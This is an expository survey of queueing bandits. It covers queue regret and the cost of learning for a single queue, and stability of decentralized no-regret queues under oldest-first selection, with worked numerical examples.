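When two radios collide, both messages are lost, but a server that receives packets from two queues still picks one and tries to serve it. At a server with μ = 0.8, the two queues together clear 0.8 packets per step, where two radios on an equally good channel would clear none. Contention therefore wastes less, but a success no longer proves that the queue was alone. Lugosi and Mehrabian's hopping and Gan's messages both depend on that inference. If two queues used the same hopping rule at a server that selects packets at random, each could get a packet through, and the rule would then treat the server as free and keep both queues there for good. Each would clear 0.4 packets per step, possibly while another good server stood idle.

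The other difference is that a queue keeps the packets it fails to clear, whereas a radio that explores for 170,000 rounds loses some messages but has no backlog afterward. If a queue with arrival rate 0.5 clears only 0.4 packets per step while it explores, it has about 17,000 packets waiting after 170,000 steps. If it then settles on a server with μ = 0.6, it needs another 170,000 steps to clear them, and with μ = 0.51 it needs 1.7 million.

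## One queue learning which server is best (2016 to 2023)

If only one queue uses the servers, a packet is returned only when the server fails. The success rate the queue observes is therefore the server's true rate, and the problem differs from an ordinary bandit problem only in carryover. *Regret of Queueing Bandits* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2016) analysed this case, and *Learning Unknown Service Rates in Queues*, published in a journal by the same authors in 2021, extended the work.

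Their queue has arrival rate λ and K servers with fixed, unknown service rates. The servers have no buffers, so the best server's rate, μ*, must exceed λ. The margin ε = μ* − λ is the speed at which the best server reduces a backlog. The gap Δ between the best and second-best service rates determines how hard the two servers are to tell apart. Unlike the queues described so far, this one can test a server even when it has nothing to send, for example with a dummy packet.

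### Queue regret

Krishnasamy and colleagues compare the learner with a queue that receives the same arrivals and always uses the best server. Queue regret is the difference between their expected backlogs at time t:

Ψ(t) = E[Q(t) − Q*(t)],

where Q is the learner's backlog and Q* the informed queue's.

Suppose λ = 0.4 and there are two servers, with rates 0.5 and 0.3. A queue that uses the worse server for its first 1,000 steps builds up a backlog of about 100 packets. The better server would have offered 200 more services, so ordinary regret is 200. But the queue would have been empty for about half of those services, so queue regret is only about 100. If the queue then switches to the better server, its backlog shrinks by 0.1 packets per step and is nearly gone after another 1,000 steps. By then queue regret is almost zero, but ordinary regret is still 200.

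Queue regret is at most ordinary regret, if ordinary regret counts all the service a learner fails to obtain, including service an empty queue could not have used. Standard bandit algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling therefore keep queue regret within order K ln t. This bound keeps growing with t, but the example suggests that queue regret does not have to.

### The backlog of a queue that knows the best server

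Even the informed queue has some packets waiting. Its stationary mean backlog is the average once the starting conditions no longer matter. If we count packets just after new ones arrive, it is

λ(1 − λ)/(μ* − λ).

For λ = 0.4 and μ* = 0.5, this gives 2.4 packets. In the long run, departures match arrivals, so the queue is non-empty in 0.4/0.5 = 80 per cent of steps. When non-empty, its length follows a geometric distribution with mean μ*(1 − λ)/(μ* − λ) = 3. Multiplying 0.8 by 3 gives 2.4.

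The earlier formula for one queue and one server, λ(1 − μ)/(μ − λ), gives 2.0 for the same rates because it counts packets after service and before the next arrival. The documentation of line_solver, a software package for queueing models, describes the two conventions as one system observed at two moments, with averages that differ by exactly the arrival rate.

By either count, the average grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. With λ fixed at 0.4, the new formula gives 24 packets at μ* = 0.41 and 240 at μ* = 0.401. Queue regret measures how many packets learning adds to these averages.

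### Why the backlog rises and then falls

In what Krishnasamy and colleagues call the early stage, the queue doesn't yet use good servers often enough to keep up with arrivals. It is rarely empty, so its errors accumulate. When ε is small, the informed queue is rarely empty either, and nearly every lost service leaves one more packet waiting. Queue regret then grows much like ordinary regret.

The late stage begins once the learning queue chooses servers well enough to empty occasionally. Whenever it is empty, its backlog is no larger than the informed queue's, whatever mistakes it made before. Only mistakes made since it was last empty can add to its current backlog.

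Suppose ordinary regret is 20 ln t and the queue was last empty 50 steps ago. At step 1,000, ordinary regret is about 138 and grows by 0.02 per step, so the last 50 steps have added about 1 packet. At step 100,000, ordinary regret is about 230 but grows by only 0.0002 per step, so the last 50 steps have added about 0.01 packets. Queue regret therefore falls like 1/t, the slope of ln t, even though ordinary regret keeps growing.

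### Bounds for the two stages

The lower bounds apply to any learner that uses each inferior server at most on the order of t^α times, for some α below 1, whatever the service rates are. Without this condition, a queue that always used server 1 would have no regret whenever server 1 happened to be best. In the late stage, such a learner has

Ψ(t) ≥ (λ/4) · D · (1 − α)(K − 1)/t

at infinitely many times t. Here D is Δ divided by the relative entropy between the worst server's rate and (μ* + 1)/2, a measure of how easily observations distinguish these two rates. In the early stage, the lower bound is

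Ψ(t) ≥ (D/2)(K − 1) ln t/ln ln t,

from a starting time that depends on K and the learner until step (K − 1)D/(2ε). The early stage therefore lasts for at least on the order of K/ε steps.

Krishnasamy and colleagues also give two algorithms, Q-UCB and Q-ThS, based on UCB and Thompson sampling. In the early stage their queue regret is at most 2K ln³ t, and in the late stage it is at most

289 K ln³ t/(ε² t).

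Apart from logarithmic factors, this depends on time in the same way as the lower bound, so no learner in this class can make queue regret fall much faster than 1/t.

The constants are far less informative. With λ = 0.4 and five servers, one with rate 0.5 and four with rate 0.33, the late lower bound is at most about 0.17/t, and the upper bound is 144,500 ln³ t/t. The proof of the upper bound also requires t to be at least e^(4/Δ²), which is about 10⁶⁰ steps. The early lower bound stops applying at step 9, so it matters only when ε is much smaller than in this example. Krishnasamy and colleagues acknowledge that their constants do not describe how the algorithms perform in practice.

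### Forced exploration

UCB and Thompson sampling decide when to explore based on the results so far. Their standard guarantees cover a whole run, but queue regret depends on the errors made since the queue was last empty. That period is short, and its length is random and depends on the algorithm's choices. Krishnasamy and colleagues found no existing results that bounded the errors over such periods.

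They therefore added forced exploration. At step t, Q-UCB and Q-ThS choose a server uniformly at random with probability

min{1, 3K ln² t/t},

and otherwise follow UCB or Thompson sampling. This gives every server enough trials for the estimates to be reliable in the late stage. The proof then shows that the queue was probably empty not long ago. It starts from a rough limit on the backlog, uses that to limit the time since the queue was last empty, and uses this time in turn to tighten the limit on the backlog. Most of the queue regret that remains comes from forced exploration since that last empty moment.

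With five servers, the formula makes nearly every choice random until about step 620. At step 10,000 the probability of a forced trial is still about 13 per cent, and by then the queue has used roughly 3,200 steps on such trials. If the servers' average service rate is below the arrival rate, the backlog grows during most of this early exploration.

The simulations suggest that forced exploration isn't necessary. Krishnasamy and colleagues compared the median results of 3,000 runs in a system with five servers, ε = 0.15 and Δ = 0.17. In the early stage, plain UCB and plain Thompson sampling did better than Q-UCB and Q-ThS, the versions with forced exploration. In the late stage, Q-UCB was slightly better than UCB, but plain Thompson sampling was still better than Q-ThS. Reducing forced exploration narrowed that gap. They left open whether plain Thompson sampling has the same guarantee.

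In other simulations from the 2016 paper, with five servers, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.17, queue regret under Q-ThS rose and then fell within 4,000 steps, long before the proof's guarantee begins. Further runs used five or seven servers and margins of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Queue regret began to fall later when the margin was smaller, and it fell more slowly with seven servers than with five. Palma Foster and Tardos found a similar rise and fall in simulations of a queue whose servers have buffers.

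### Testing servers while the queue is empty

A queue loses little by testing a bad server when it has no packets to send. Stahlbuhk, Shrader and Modiano (2020), in *Learning Algorithms for Minimizing Queue Length Regret*, used this to improve on the 1/t rate. They added up queue regret over all steps, so each extra packet counts once for every step it waits. If queue regret falls like 1/t, this total grows like ln T over T steps. They proved that a queue can keep the total below a constant, however long it runs.

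The simplest version of their method applies when every server can serve packets faster than they arrive. Each time the queue becomes empty, the method tests one server at random. When packets arrive again, it uses the server with the best test results until the queue is next empty. The probability that a wrong server looks best shrinks exponentially with the number of tests, and each busy period spent on a wrong server adds a finite expected regret, so the total expected regret is finite.

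This version can fail if some servers are slower than the arrival rate. With λ = 0.4 and service rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the worse server may succeed in its first test while the better one fails. If the queue then uses the worse server, there is a 36 per cent chance that it never empties again, and so never runs another test. The full method therefore uses the server that seems best for at most p steps in the p-th busy period. If packets are still waiting after that, the queue explores again until they are gone.

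A learner that ignores the backlog can't achieve a constant total. For some service rates, it must try the worse server on the order of ln T times, and at least a fraction λ of those trials happen while a packet is waiting.

The advantage also depends on when packets arrive. In the model of Stahlbuhk and colleagues, a packet can't be served until the step after it arrives, so testing servers while the queue is empty delays no packets. In the model of Krishnasamy and colleagues, a packet can arrive and leave in the same step, so testing a bad server may delay a packet that arrives in that step. Dummy packets may also be impossible outside communication networks. A call centre, for example, can't test an agent when there is no caller. With several queues, dummy packets could take service away from real ones.

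### The cost of learning

A method can have excellent late behaviour and still build up a huge backlog first. Stahlbuhk and colleagues acknowledge that the policies in their proofs can have large regret at the start. Freund, Lykouris and Weng (2023), in *Quantifying the Cost of Learning in Queueing Systems*, proposed a measure that includes this period. They average the extra backlog over the first T steps and take the largest value over all T:

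cost of learning = max over T of (1/T) Σₜ E[Q(t) − Q*(t)],

with the sum running from step 1 to step T. An expanded version from 2025, *The Transient Cost of Learning in Queueing Systems*, calls this the transient cost.

In the earlier example, where the queue used the wrong server for 1,000 steps, the extra backlog rose to 100 packets and took another 1,000 steps to clear. Averaged over all steps so far, the extra backlog peaks at about 59 packets around step 1,414, then falls to 1 packet by step 100,000 and 0.1 by step 1,000,000. If the queue had used the wrong server for 2,000 steps, the peak would have been twice as high, but queue regret would again have returned to zero. A measure of late behaviour hardly distinguishes the two cases, although packets waited much longer in the second. By Little's law, the average wait is the average backlog divided by the arrival rate, so 59 extra packets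 correspond to roughly 150 extra steps per packet.

Freund and colleagues proved that, for any learner, some arrival and service rates with margin ε make the cost at least

K/(2¹⁴ ε),

provided that there are at least 2¹⁴ servers (16,384) and ε is at most 0.25. The hard case has one server with rate λ + ε and others with rate λ − ε. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² trials per server, or K/ε² steps in all. While the queue mostly uses the wrong servers, its backlog grows by about ε per step, so it reaches the order of K/ε. An informed queue has a backlog of order 1/ε, so not knowing the rates can multiply the backlog by about the number of servers.

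This early period lasts on the order of K/ε² steps, longer than the K/ε steps in the bound of Krishnasamy and colleagues. Their analysis keeps the gap Δ fixed as ε shrinks. In the hard case here, Δ is 2ε, so the servers become harder to tell apart as the margin shrinks.

Plain UCB comes close to the lower bound without forced exploration. Its cost is at most

[323K + 64K(ln K + 2 ln(1/ε))]/ε.

For five servers and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 36,000 packets, so it is useful for showing how the cost scales, not for predicting it. Halving the margin slightly more than doubles the bound. According to Freund and colleagues, the earlier analyses also imply limits on this cost, which grow at least as fast as 1/ε² in Krishnasamy and colleagues' analysis and 1/ε⁴ in Stahlbuhk and colleagues'. Halving the margin would multiply the first limit by at least 4 and the second by at least 16.

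The proof treats the two stages separately. For the early stage, it counts only the services lost by choosing servers more than ε/2 worse than the best, because any other server's service rate still exceeds the arrival rate by at least ε/2. UCB loses at most on the order of K ln T/ε services this way, and the average backlog is at most this loss plus 3/ε.

For later times, Freund and colleagues use the square of the backlog as a potential function, a single number that summarises the backlog and tends to fall whenever it is large. With λ = 0.4 and 100 packets waiting, using a server with μ = 0.5 lowers the square by 19.5 on average, while using one with μ = 0.3 raises it by about 20.5. A mistake therefore does more harm when the backlog is long, and the backlog has no fixed limit.

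The proof controls this harm with a simple observation. The backlog grows by at most one packet per step, so it can reach M packets only after passing through every smaller number. The backlogs along the way add up to at least M²/2. A high peak thus implies many steps with a substantial backlog, during which good choices push the potential function down. This gives an average backlog of at most

4/ε + (8/ε²) · E[L²]/T,

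where L is the service lost on clearly worse servers. Since L grows only like ln T under UCB, the second term goes to zero. With a loss of order √T, which is the best general guarantee for algorithms such as EXP3, L²/T would not shrink, and the argument would fail to show that the effect of learning disappears.

Freund and colleagues also simulated UCB and Q-UCB with λ = 0.45 and a best server with rate 0.55, averaging over 30 runs. The two algorithms had practically the same backlog late in the run, but UCB's average backlog peaked lower. Freund and colleagues recommend queue regret for long runs in which every waiting packet is equally harmful, and their own measure when runs are short or when long queues are especially harmful.

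### Changing services and different kinds of packets

These guarantees require fixed service rates. *A Parameter-Free Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy for Queueing Bandits* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives a policy that also works when arrivals and services follow any sequence fixed in advance. It tests servers at random while the queue is empty and then uses the one that looks best. During each busy period, it also tracks the backlog that would remain if every service had succeeded. No server could have left a smaller backlog, so the difference between this and the real backlog is an upper bound on how far the queue has fallen behind the best fixed server. If the difference grows too large, or the busy period lasts too long, the policy switches to a fresh copy of EXP3-IX, a variant of EXP3 with a high-probability guarantee, until the queue is empty.

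For arbitrary sequences, the backlog exceeds that of the best fixed server by at most order √(KL), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the length of the longest busy period. The previous bound, from Krishnakumar and Sinha in 2025, was √K · T^(3/4). Over a million steps with no busy period longer than 10,000 steps, the part of the bound that depends on time falls from about 32,000 to 100. If the services are random with fixed rates, the same policy keeps total queue regret below a constant, as the method of Stahlbuhk and colleagues does. To achieve this, the policy must check for a new arrival before choosing a server.

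The constant includes a term of order 1/ε⁸, which is 100 million at ε = 0.1, so it is of little use for estimating the early backlog. In simulations with λ = 0.5 and service rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, Lee and Kim's policy had lower queue regret over 10,000 steps than three earlier methods, including Q-ThS, but late in the run the backlog under Q-ThS fell below that of the new policy. When the services changed over time, Krishnakumar and Sinha's algorithm did best.

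In another recent version of the model, the success rate depends on the packet as well as the server. *Queue Length Regret Bounds for Contextual Queueing Bandits* (Bae, Kang and Lee, 2026) introduced this version, where each packet has known features and the queue must learn how these affect the success rate. Comparing backlogs becomes harder because the learner and the informed queue may have different packets left. *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (2026) applies the idea to requests for language models, where a user's retry shows that an answer was unsatisfactory.

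Queue regret still falls in this version, but more slowly than 1/t. The first bounds for packets with random features were of order T^(−1/4). *Algorithm for Contextual Queueing Bandits with Rate-Optimal Queue Length Regret* (2026) improved this to T^(−1/2) and proved that no algorithm can beat that rate by more than logarithmic factors. At a million steps, T^(−1/4) is about 0.03 and T^(−1/2) is 0.001.

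### Several queues under one scheduler

Krishnasamy and colleagues also extended their results to several queues, with at least as many servers as queues. But a single scheduler sees every queue's outcomes and assigns the servers in each step, so two queues never send packets to the same server at once. Forced exploration uses a set of K such assignments that together cover every pair of queue and server.

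The extension also requires each queue to have a different best server, fast enough to keep that queue stable. This can happen if the success rate depends on both the queue and the server, as when different workers suit different jobs. In the standard model the rate depends only on the server, so all queues have the same best server and the condition always fails with two or more queues. Freund and colleagues drop this requirement but still rely on a central scheduler, which gives priority to longer queues. They obtain a cost of order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

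## Selfish queues and twice the capacity (2020)

When several queues share servers without a scheduler, each queue runs its own learning algorithm, and queues that find the same good server compete for it. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that having more than twice the capacity a scheduler would need makes up for this lack of coordination, if servers take the oldest packet first and every queue is a no-regret learner.

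The exact condition is that, for some η above zero and every k from 1 to n,

½ (1 − η)(μ₁ + … + μₖ) ≥ λ₁ + … + λₖ.

A central controller could therefore keep the system stable even if every service rate fell by half, and η measures the spare capacity that would remain. Take two queues with arrival rates 0.3 and 0.2 and two servers with service rates 0.8 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.8/0.3, about 2.67, and 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. The capacity factor is the smaller ratio, 2.4, so η is 1 − 2/2.4, or 1/6.

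For some sufficiently large window length w, each queue's regret over every window of w steps must also be a small fraction of w with probability at least 1 − η/(128n). The system is then strongly stable in Gaitonde and Tardos's sense, meaning that every power of the backlog is bounded on average. The queues may use different algorithms, and they don't have to find the best server or settle into an equilibrium, where no queue could do better by changing its own choice.

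Results of this kind belong to the study of the price of anarchy, which compares what selfish agents achieve with what a coordinator could. Tardos's slides, *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queueing Systems*, compare the theorem with a result on road traffic that Tim Roughgarden and Tardos published in 2002. If drivers each choose the quickest route for themselves, their total delay is at most what the best coordinated plan would cause with twice the traffic. Nothing carries over from one round to the next in that model, but the queuing theorem gives a similar guarantee even though unserved packets do carry over.

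The journal version, *The Price of Anarchy of Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2023), also states that the factor of 2 is tight, meaning that no smaller factor is enough for all no-regret queues.

### Ages instead of queue lengths

The proof tracks the age of each queue's oldest packet rather than the number of packets waiting. If the oldest packet in a queue with arrival rate λ is T steps old, the queue holds about λT packets, because a new packet arrived with probability λ in each of those steps.

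Gaitonde and Tardos then use the principle of deferred decisions to postpone the random draws for later arrivals. In the real system, the packets behind the oldest one have already arrived. But as long as the queue's choices don't depend on how many there are, the system behaves in exactly the same way if we draw the next packet's arrival time only after the oldest packet has cleared.

The gap between arrivals follows a geometric distribution with average 1/λ. While a queue has packets, its age rises by 1 in every step and falls by one such gap whenever a packet clears. With λ = 0.25, each cleared packet lowers the age by 4 steps on average. To keep its age from growing, the queue must therefore clear packets at least as fast as they arrive, which is one every four steps on average.

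Postponing the draws makes the gaps independent of everything that has happened so far. If the proof used all waiting packets instead, it would have to account for how one queue's unusually busy period affects its own future and that of every queue it competes with.

### A potential function made from ages

To summarise the backlog in one number, Gaitonde and Tardos use the potential function

Φ = ½ Σᵢ λᵢTᵢ(Tᵢ − 1),

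where Tᵢ is the age of the oldest packet in queue i. To see where this comes from, pick a threshold τ. A queue whose oldest packet has age T holds, on average, about λ(T − τ) packets of age τ or more. Adding these numbers over all queues and then over all thresholds gives Φ. A packet of age 100 counts once for each threshold up to 100, so Φ is roughly the total age of all waiting packets.

Suppose the two queues in the example have ages 100 and 50. Then Φ is ½(0.3 × 100 × 99 + 0.2 × 50 × 49) = 1,730. If no packet clears, one step of ageing raises Φ to 1,770. In general, ageing adds Σ λᵢTᵢ per step, which here is 30 + 10 = 40.

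Clearing a packet lowers Φ by about the packet's age. While the queue remains backlogged, the exact average drop is T − 1/λ, or about 97 for the first queue and 45 for the second. If the first queue clears a packet in 40 per cent of steps and the second in 10 per cent, clearing lowers Φ by about 43 per step, slightly more than the 40 that ageing adds. Φ can therefore fall even while the second queue, which receives packets at a rate of 0.2, is getting longer. As that queue ages, clearing each of its packets lowers Φ by more, and servers that take the oldest packet first serve it more often.

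### Where the factor of 2 comes from

The proof tracks Φ over windows of w steps. The main task is to show that the queues clear enough old packets without coordination.

For a fixed threshold τ, a packet is old if it has already waited at least τ steps when the window begins. A queue is old if it still has such a packet when the window ends. Because queues send their oldest packets first, an old queue has an old packet to send in every step of the window.

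Now consider a server with service rate μ. In about μw steps of the window, it would succeed if it had a packet. In each of these steps, one of two things happens:

- At least one queue sends it an old packet. The server takes the oldest packet it receives, so it clears an old one.
- No queue sends it an old packet. Call this an opening. Any old queue that had sent its packet there would have had priority, and the packet would have cleared.

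An old queue that always used this server would therefore have cleared at least as many packets as there were openings. Since its regret is low, it must have cleared nearly that many across the servers it actually used. So either this server clears many old packets, or it leaves many openings and every old queue clears nearly as many packets as there are openings.

In a window of 10,000 steps, the better server in the example would succeed about 8,000 times and the weaker one about 4,000. Suppose both queues are old, always use the better server and share it equally. The better server then clears 8,000 old packets and leaves no openings, while the weaker server leaves 4,000 openings. Each queue clears 4,000 packets, as many as it would have cleared by always using the weaker server, so neither has any regret. Together they clear 8,000 of a possible 12,000 packets.

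To get a general bound, we can pair each of the k old queues with a different one of the k best servers. This way of doing the sum comes from Fu, Hu and Lin (2022), in *Stability of Decentralized Queueing Networks Beyond Complete Bipartite Cases*. Let Nᵢ be the number of old packets that queue i clears and Lⱼ the number that server j clears. The number of openings at server j is its number of possible successes minus Lⱼ, so for each pair

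Nᵢ + Lⱼ ≥ (possible successes of server j) − (regret of queue i).

Add up these inequalities over all pairs. If N is the total number of old packets that clear in the window, the Nᵢ add up to at most N, and so do the Lⱼ. Hence

2N ≥ (μ₁ + … + μₖ)w − (total regret),

apart from small random deviations. The 2 appears because the sum can count the same packet twice, once as a success of its queue and once as a success of its server. Without coordination, the old queues therefore clear at least about half of what the k best servers could handle, and doubling the capacity makes up for the other half.

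Gaitonde and Tardos originally compared every old queue with each of the best servers. With k old queues and m servers, this guarantees a fraction k/(k + min(m, k)) of the capacity. The fraction is one half when there are at least as many servers as old queues, and larger when there are fewer servers. For example, ten old queues with two servers are guaranteed 10/12 of the capacity, because few openings can remain with so many old queues.

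### Subtracting the effect of ageing

This bound holds for every threshold τ at once. With a high threshold, only the queues with the very oldest packets count as old, and with a low one nearly all backlogged queues do. Adding up the bounds over all thresholds pairs the oldest queue with the best server, the next oldest with the next best, and so on. For the two queues in the example, if T₁ is at least T₂ and both are large, clearing lowers Φ on average by at least about

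½(0.8T₁ + 0.4T₂) = 0.4T₁ + 0.2T₂

per step, while ageing raises it by 0.3T₁ + 0.2T₂. The net effect is a fall of at least 0.1T₁ per step. If the second queue is the older one, the best server is paired with it instead, and Φ still falls. The capacity condition guarantees the same for any number of queues and any combination of large ages.

Over a full window, the net fall is at least

(η/2) w Σ λᵢτᵢ − ½ w² Σ λᵢ,

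where τᵢ is how old queue i's oldest remaining packet was at the start of the window, or zero if no packet from before the window remains. The second term comes from the extra ageing within the window itself. It doesn't depend on the starting ages, so the first term outweighs it once the ages are large compared with w/η.

All this assumes a good window, in which arrivals and services are close to their averages and all regrets are low. At least a fraction 1 − η/64 of windows are good. In units of w Σ λᵢTᵢ, with the ages measured at the start of the window, a good window lowers Φ by at least η/8. A bad window raises Φ by at most 2, even if no packet clears. Averaged over all windows, bad windows therefore add at most η/32 per window. Good windows remove at least η/16, since they make up more than half of the total, so Φ still falls on average.

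With η = 1/6, one bad window can undo the guaranteed decrease from as many as 96 good ones, so the regret bounds must hold with high probability.

### From downward drift to a bounded backlog

A quantity that tends to fall whenever it is large can still have an unbounded average. Pemantle and Rosenthal (1998), in *Moment conditions for a sequence with negative drift to be uniformly bounded*, give an example that they credit to Madhu Sudan. At step n, the quantity is either n or 0. From n it rises to n + 1 with probability 1 − 2/n and drops to 0 with probability 2/n, so on average it falls by more than 1. From 0 it jumps to n + 1 with probability 1/n. With a suitable start, the quantity equals n with probability 1/3 at every step, so its average is n/3, which grows without bound.

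The trouble is the size of the jumps, and Pemantle and Rosenthal's theorem limits them. Let X₀, X₁, … be a sequence of random numbers that starts at or below some level J, and suppose that two conditions hold whatever has happened before:

1. Whenever the sequence is above J, its average change in the next step is at most −a, for some fixed a > 0.
2. The average of |Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ|ᵖ is at most a constant V, for some p greater than 2.

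Then for every positive r below p − 1, the average of the r-th power of Xₙ (counting negative values as zero) stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n. The condition p > 2 is necessary, as Pemantle and Rosenthal show by constructing sequences that meet both conditions with p = 2 but whose averages grow without limit. Their motivation also came from networks where an adversary could add packets in almost any pattern, as long as the network could keep up on average.

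The second condition covers downward jumps as well as upward ones. Suppose that at each step a positive number x drops to 0 with probability 1.5/(x + 1) and otherwise rises by 1. At x = 99, for example, the probability of a drop is 1.5 per cent. The average change is always −0.5, and x never rises by more than 1 in a step. Yet its long-run average is infinite, because all the downward drift comes from rare drops to 0, and x can climb very high between them.

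Without deferred decisions, a queue could, in an extremely unlikely case, hold one packet that is a million steps old and have received no others since. When that packet clears, the queue's age drops from a million to zero. No fixed V covers every such history, so the theorem would not apply. When the draws are postponed, the drop is a fresh random gap with average 1/λ, however old the packet was.

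Gaitonde and Tardos apply the theorem to √Φ, measured once per window. They use √Φ rather than Φ because the change in Φ over a window grows with the ages. The square root is roughly proportional to the ages, and its change over a window, raised to any power p, has a bound that doesn't depend on them. The theorem then bounds the average of every power of √Φ. The backlogs are bounded too, because a queue receives at most one packet per step and so can't hold many more packets than its age in steps.

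The proof's constants are very large. In the example with a capacity factor of 2.4, the estimate for random arrivals requires windows of at least 76 million steps. The proof establishes a downward drift only when Σ λᵢTᵢ exceeds 64 times the window length, which corresponds to nearly 5 billion waiting packets. The theorem shows that the backlog doesn't grow forever, but it doesn't predict how long the queues will be.

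### Why servers should not pick at random

The proof relies on the selection rule to show that an old queue would have had priority in every opening. If servers instead pick at random among the packets they receive, they can choose younger packets over older ones, and the argument fails.

Random selection still allows a simple guarantee, but it requires a capacity factor above n, the number of queues. The best server then has μ₁ > nλ₁. It selects any given packet with probability at least 1/n, however many other queues send packets there. A queue that always used this server would therefore succeed with probability at least μ₁/n in each step, which exceeds λ₁ and hence the queue's own arrival rate. A backlogged queue with low regret must do nearly as well. But with a thousand queues, this guarantee requires a thousand times the capacity that a central controller would need.

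Gaitonde and Tardos proved that no constant factor will do. For large n, they construct systems whose capacity factor grows like n^(1/3), in which every queue has low regret but the backlog still grows forever. With a million queues, their example looks like this:

| | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Busy queue | 1 | λ = 0.02 |
| Quiet queues | 999,999 | λ = 0.0001 |
| Good server | 1 | μ = 0.5 |
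| Weak servers | 999,999 | μ = 0.0099 |

In each step, about 100 quiet queues receive a packet. Suppose 49 quiet queues and the busy queue use the good server, while every other quiet queue with a packet uses a weak server of its own. Each of the 50 packets at the good server clears with probability 0.5/50 = 0.01. A queue that left for a weak server would succeed with probability 0.0099, and one that moved from a weak server to the good one would succeed with probability 0.5/51, about 0.0098. No queue can do better by moving, so all of them have low regret.

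But the busy queue receives 0.02 packets per step and clears only 0.01, so after a million steps it has a backlog of about 10,000 packets. The capacity factor is 0.5/0.02 = 25, and a central controller could easily handle this traffic by giving the good server to the busy queue. The quiet queues hardly need that server, since a weak one can handle 99 times their arrivals. But they gain slightly by using it, and together they crowd out the busy queue.

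If servers take the oldest packet first, this can't continue. As the busy queue's backlog grows, its packets become older than those of the quiet queues, and the good server takes them first. The quiet queues then succeed less often there and have a reason to switch to the weak servers. Priority by age gives better service to whichever queue is falling behind, without anyone having to know the arrival rates.

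In the example, an imaginary scheduler suggests each queue's choice, and Gaitonde and Tardos show that no queue would have reason to deviate. They don't show that queues running EXP3 would arrive at this pattern by themselves, but the example does rule out any guarantee based on low regret alone. They also made little effort to find the best exponent, so the factor needed under random selection could lie anywhere between the order of n^(1/3) and n. In a follow-up, *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*, Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) add that random selection can still fail if queues evaluate their choices over the long run instead of step by step.

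### How realistic the assumptions are

Oldest-first selection depends on correct timestamps. The model treats queues as selfish when they choose servers but assumes they report their packets' ages truthfully. A queue that stamped its packets with earlier times would get priority over packets that had waited longer. The other queues could then no longer rely on the openings, and the bound on old packets would fail. A real network would need timestamps that senders can't alter, or some way to check them. Small clock errors are probably less of a problem, because the proof concerns ages far larger than any fixed error.

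The assumption of immediate feedback is also unrealistic, since a real router may send many more packets before an acknowledgement returns. A fixed delay might only require longer windows, but the proof does not cover it. Gaitonde and Tardos leave delayed feedback to future work, along with networks in which a packet needs a complete path.

Deferred decisions work only if queues ignore their own length. EXP3 and its variants satisfy this because they use only past successes and failures. The assumption excludes, for example, a queue that explores less when many packets are waiting, which might be sensible. The assumption seems to be needed for this proof more than for the system itself, because Fu and colleagues later did without it in a version where servers give priority to the longest queue.

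The demands on the learning algorithm are harder to meet. Each queue's regret may be too high in at most a fraction η/(128n) of windows. For 100 queues and η = 0.1, that is one window in 128,000. An algorithm such as EXP3.P can achieve this, but the right failure probability and window length depend on η, the number of queues, and the arrival and service rates, none of which a queue knows. With the freezing technique, queues don't have to agree on when a window begins, but they still have to use the same window length. Gaitonde and Tardos acknowledge that this requires some mild synchronisation and ask whether a different analysis could avoid it.

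### Servers that only some queues can use

In the standard model, every queue can use every server. Fu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their first extension, each queue can use only some of the servers. A packet still leaves the system as soon as one server successfully serves it, and servers still take the oldest packet first.

Their condition concerns groups of queues. For every group, it must be possible to assign different servers to the queues, using only servers that they can reach and leaving out some queues if necessary, so that

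½ (1 − β) × (total service rate of the assigned servers) > total arrival rate of the group,

with the same β > 0 for all groups. If this holds and the queues have low regret with high probability, the system is strongly stable. When every queue can reach every server, the condition is essentially the one in the original theorem.

Any system that a central controller could keep stable with twice the arrivals meets this condition. Some systems that meet it could not be kept stable with twice the arrivals, as an example by Fu and colleagues shows. With rounded numbers, queue 1 has λ = 0.25 and can use server A, with μ = 0.51, or server B, with μ = 0.26. Queue 2 has λ = 0.125 and can use only server A. The maximum service rate is 0.51 for queue 1 alone, 0.51 for queue 2 alone, and 0.77 for both together. Each figure is more than twice the corresponding total arrival rate, so the condition holds.

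A central controller, however, could not handle twice the arrivals. Queue 2 would need server A in about 49 per cent of steps. Queue 1 would have server A in the other 51 per cent and server B the rest of the time, which gives it 0.39 packets per step, below the 0.5 it would need. The most a controller could handle is about 1.64 times the arrivals. The no-regret queues are stable even though the spare capacity is well below a factor of 2. This is possible because central control has to satisfy its condition for every weighting of the queues, whereas the proof for learners needs the condition only for groups in which every queue counts equally. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the lack of coordination tends to matter less when queues have fewer servers to choose from.

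They also improve the original theorem for systems in which every queue can use every server. Instead of twice the arrivals, the k best servers need to handle only slightly more than

(2k − 1)/k

times the arrivals of the k busiest queues. This is 1 for k = 1, 1.5 for k = 2 and 1.9 for k = 10. With two queues, a capacity factor above 1.5 is therefore enough. The improvement comes from a success that the original count leaves out. If a queue had always used server j, it would have cleared packets in the openings there, but also in the steps when it really did use server j and succeeded. Including these successes removes some of the double counting. The effect is large when there are few queues and disappears as their number grows, so it doesn't conflict with the result that 2 is tight in general.

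### Packets that pass through several servers

In a real network, a packet usually crosses several routers before reaching its destination. Fu and colleagues' second extension arranges the servers in layers. When an intermediate server successfully serves a packet, the packet joins that server's queue, and the server then chooses where to send it next. Packets can only move forward through the layers, so they never loop.

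If queues still count a success whenever the next server accepts their packet, and servers still take the oldest packet first, no constant capacity factor is enough. In the counterexample, each of two sources can use its own fast server or a shared one. The shared server can pass on packets quickly enough, and a central controller would use it. Each source has low regret if it uses its own server, because its packets get through the first step more often there. But packets then pile up at these servers, which can't pass them on fast enough. For any constant, Fu and colleagues can choose the rates so that the system fails even after all service rates rise by that factor.

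They solve this by changing both the reward and the selection rule. When a packet moves from queue i to server j, queue i earns

Qᵢ − Qⱼ,

the difference between the two queue lengths, and nothing if the packet fails. Servers give priority to packets from the longest queue instead of the oldest packets. A queue now has no reason to send packets to a server whose own queue is longer, so packets stop flowing towards congested servers.

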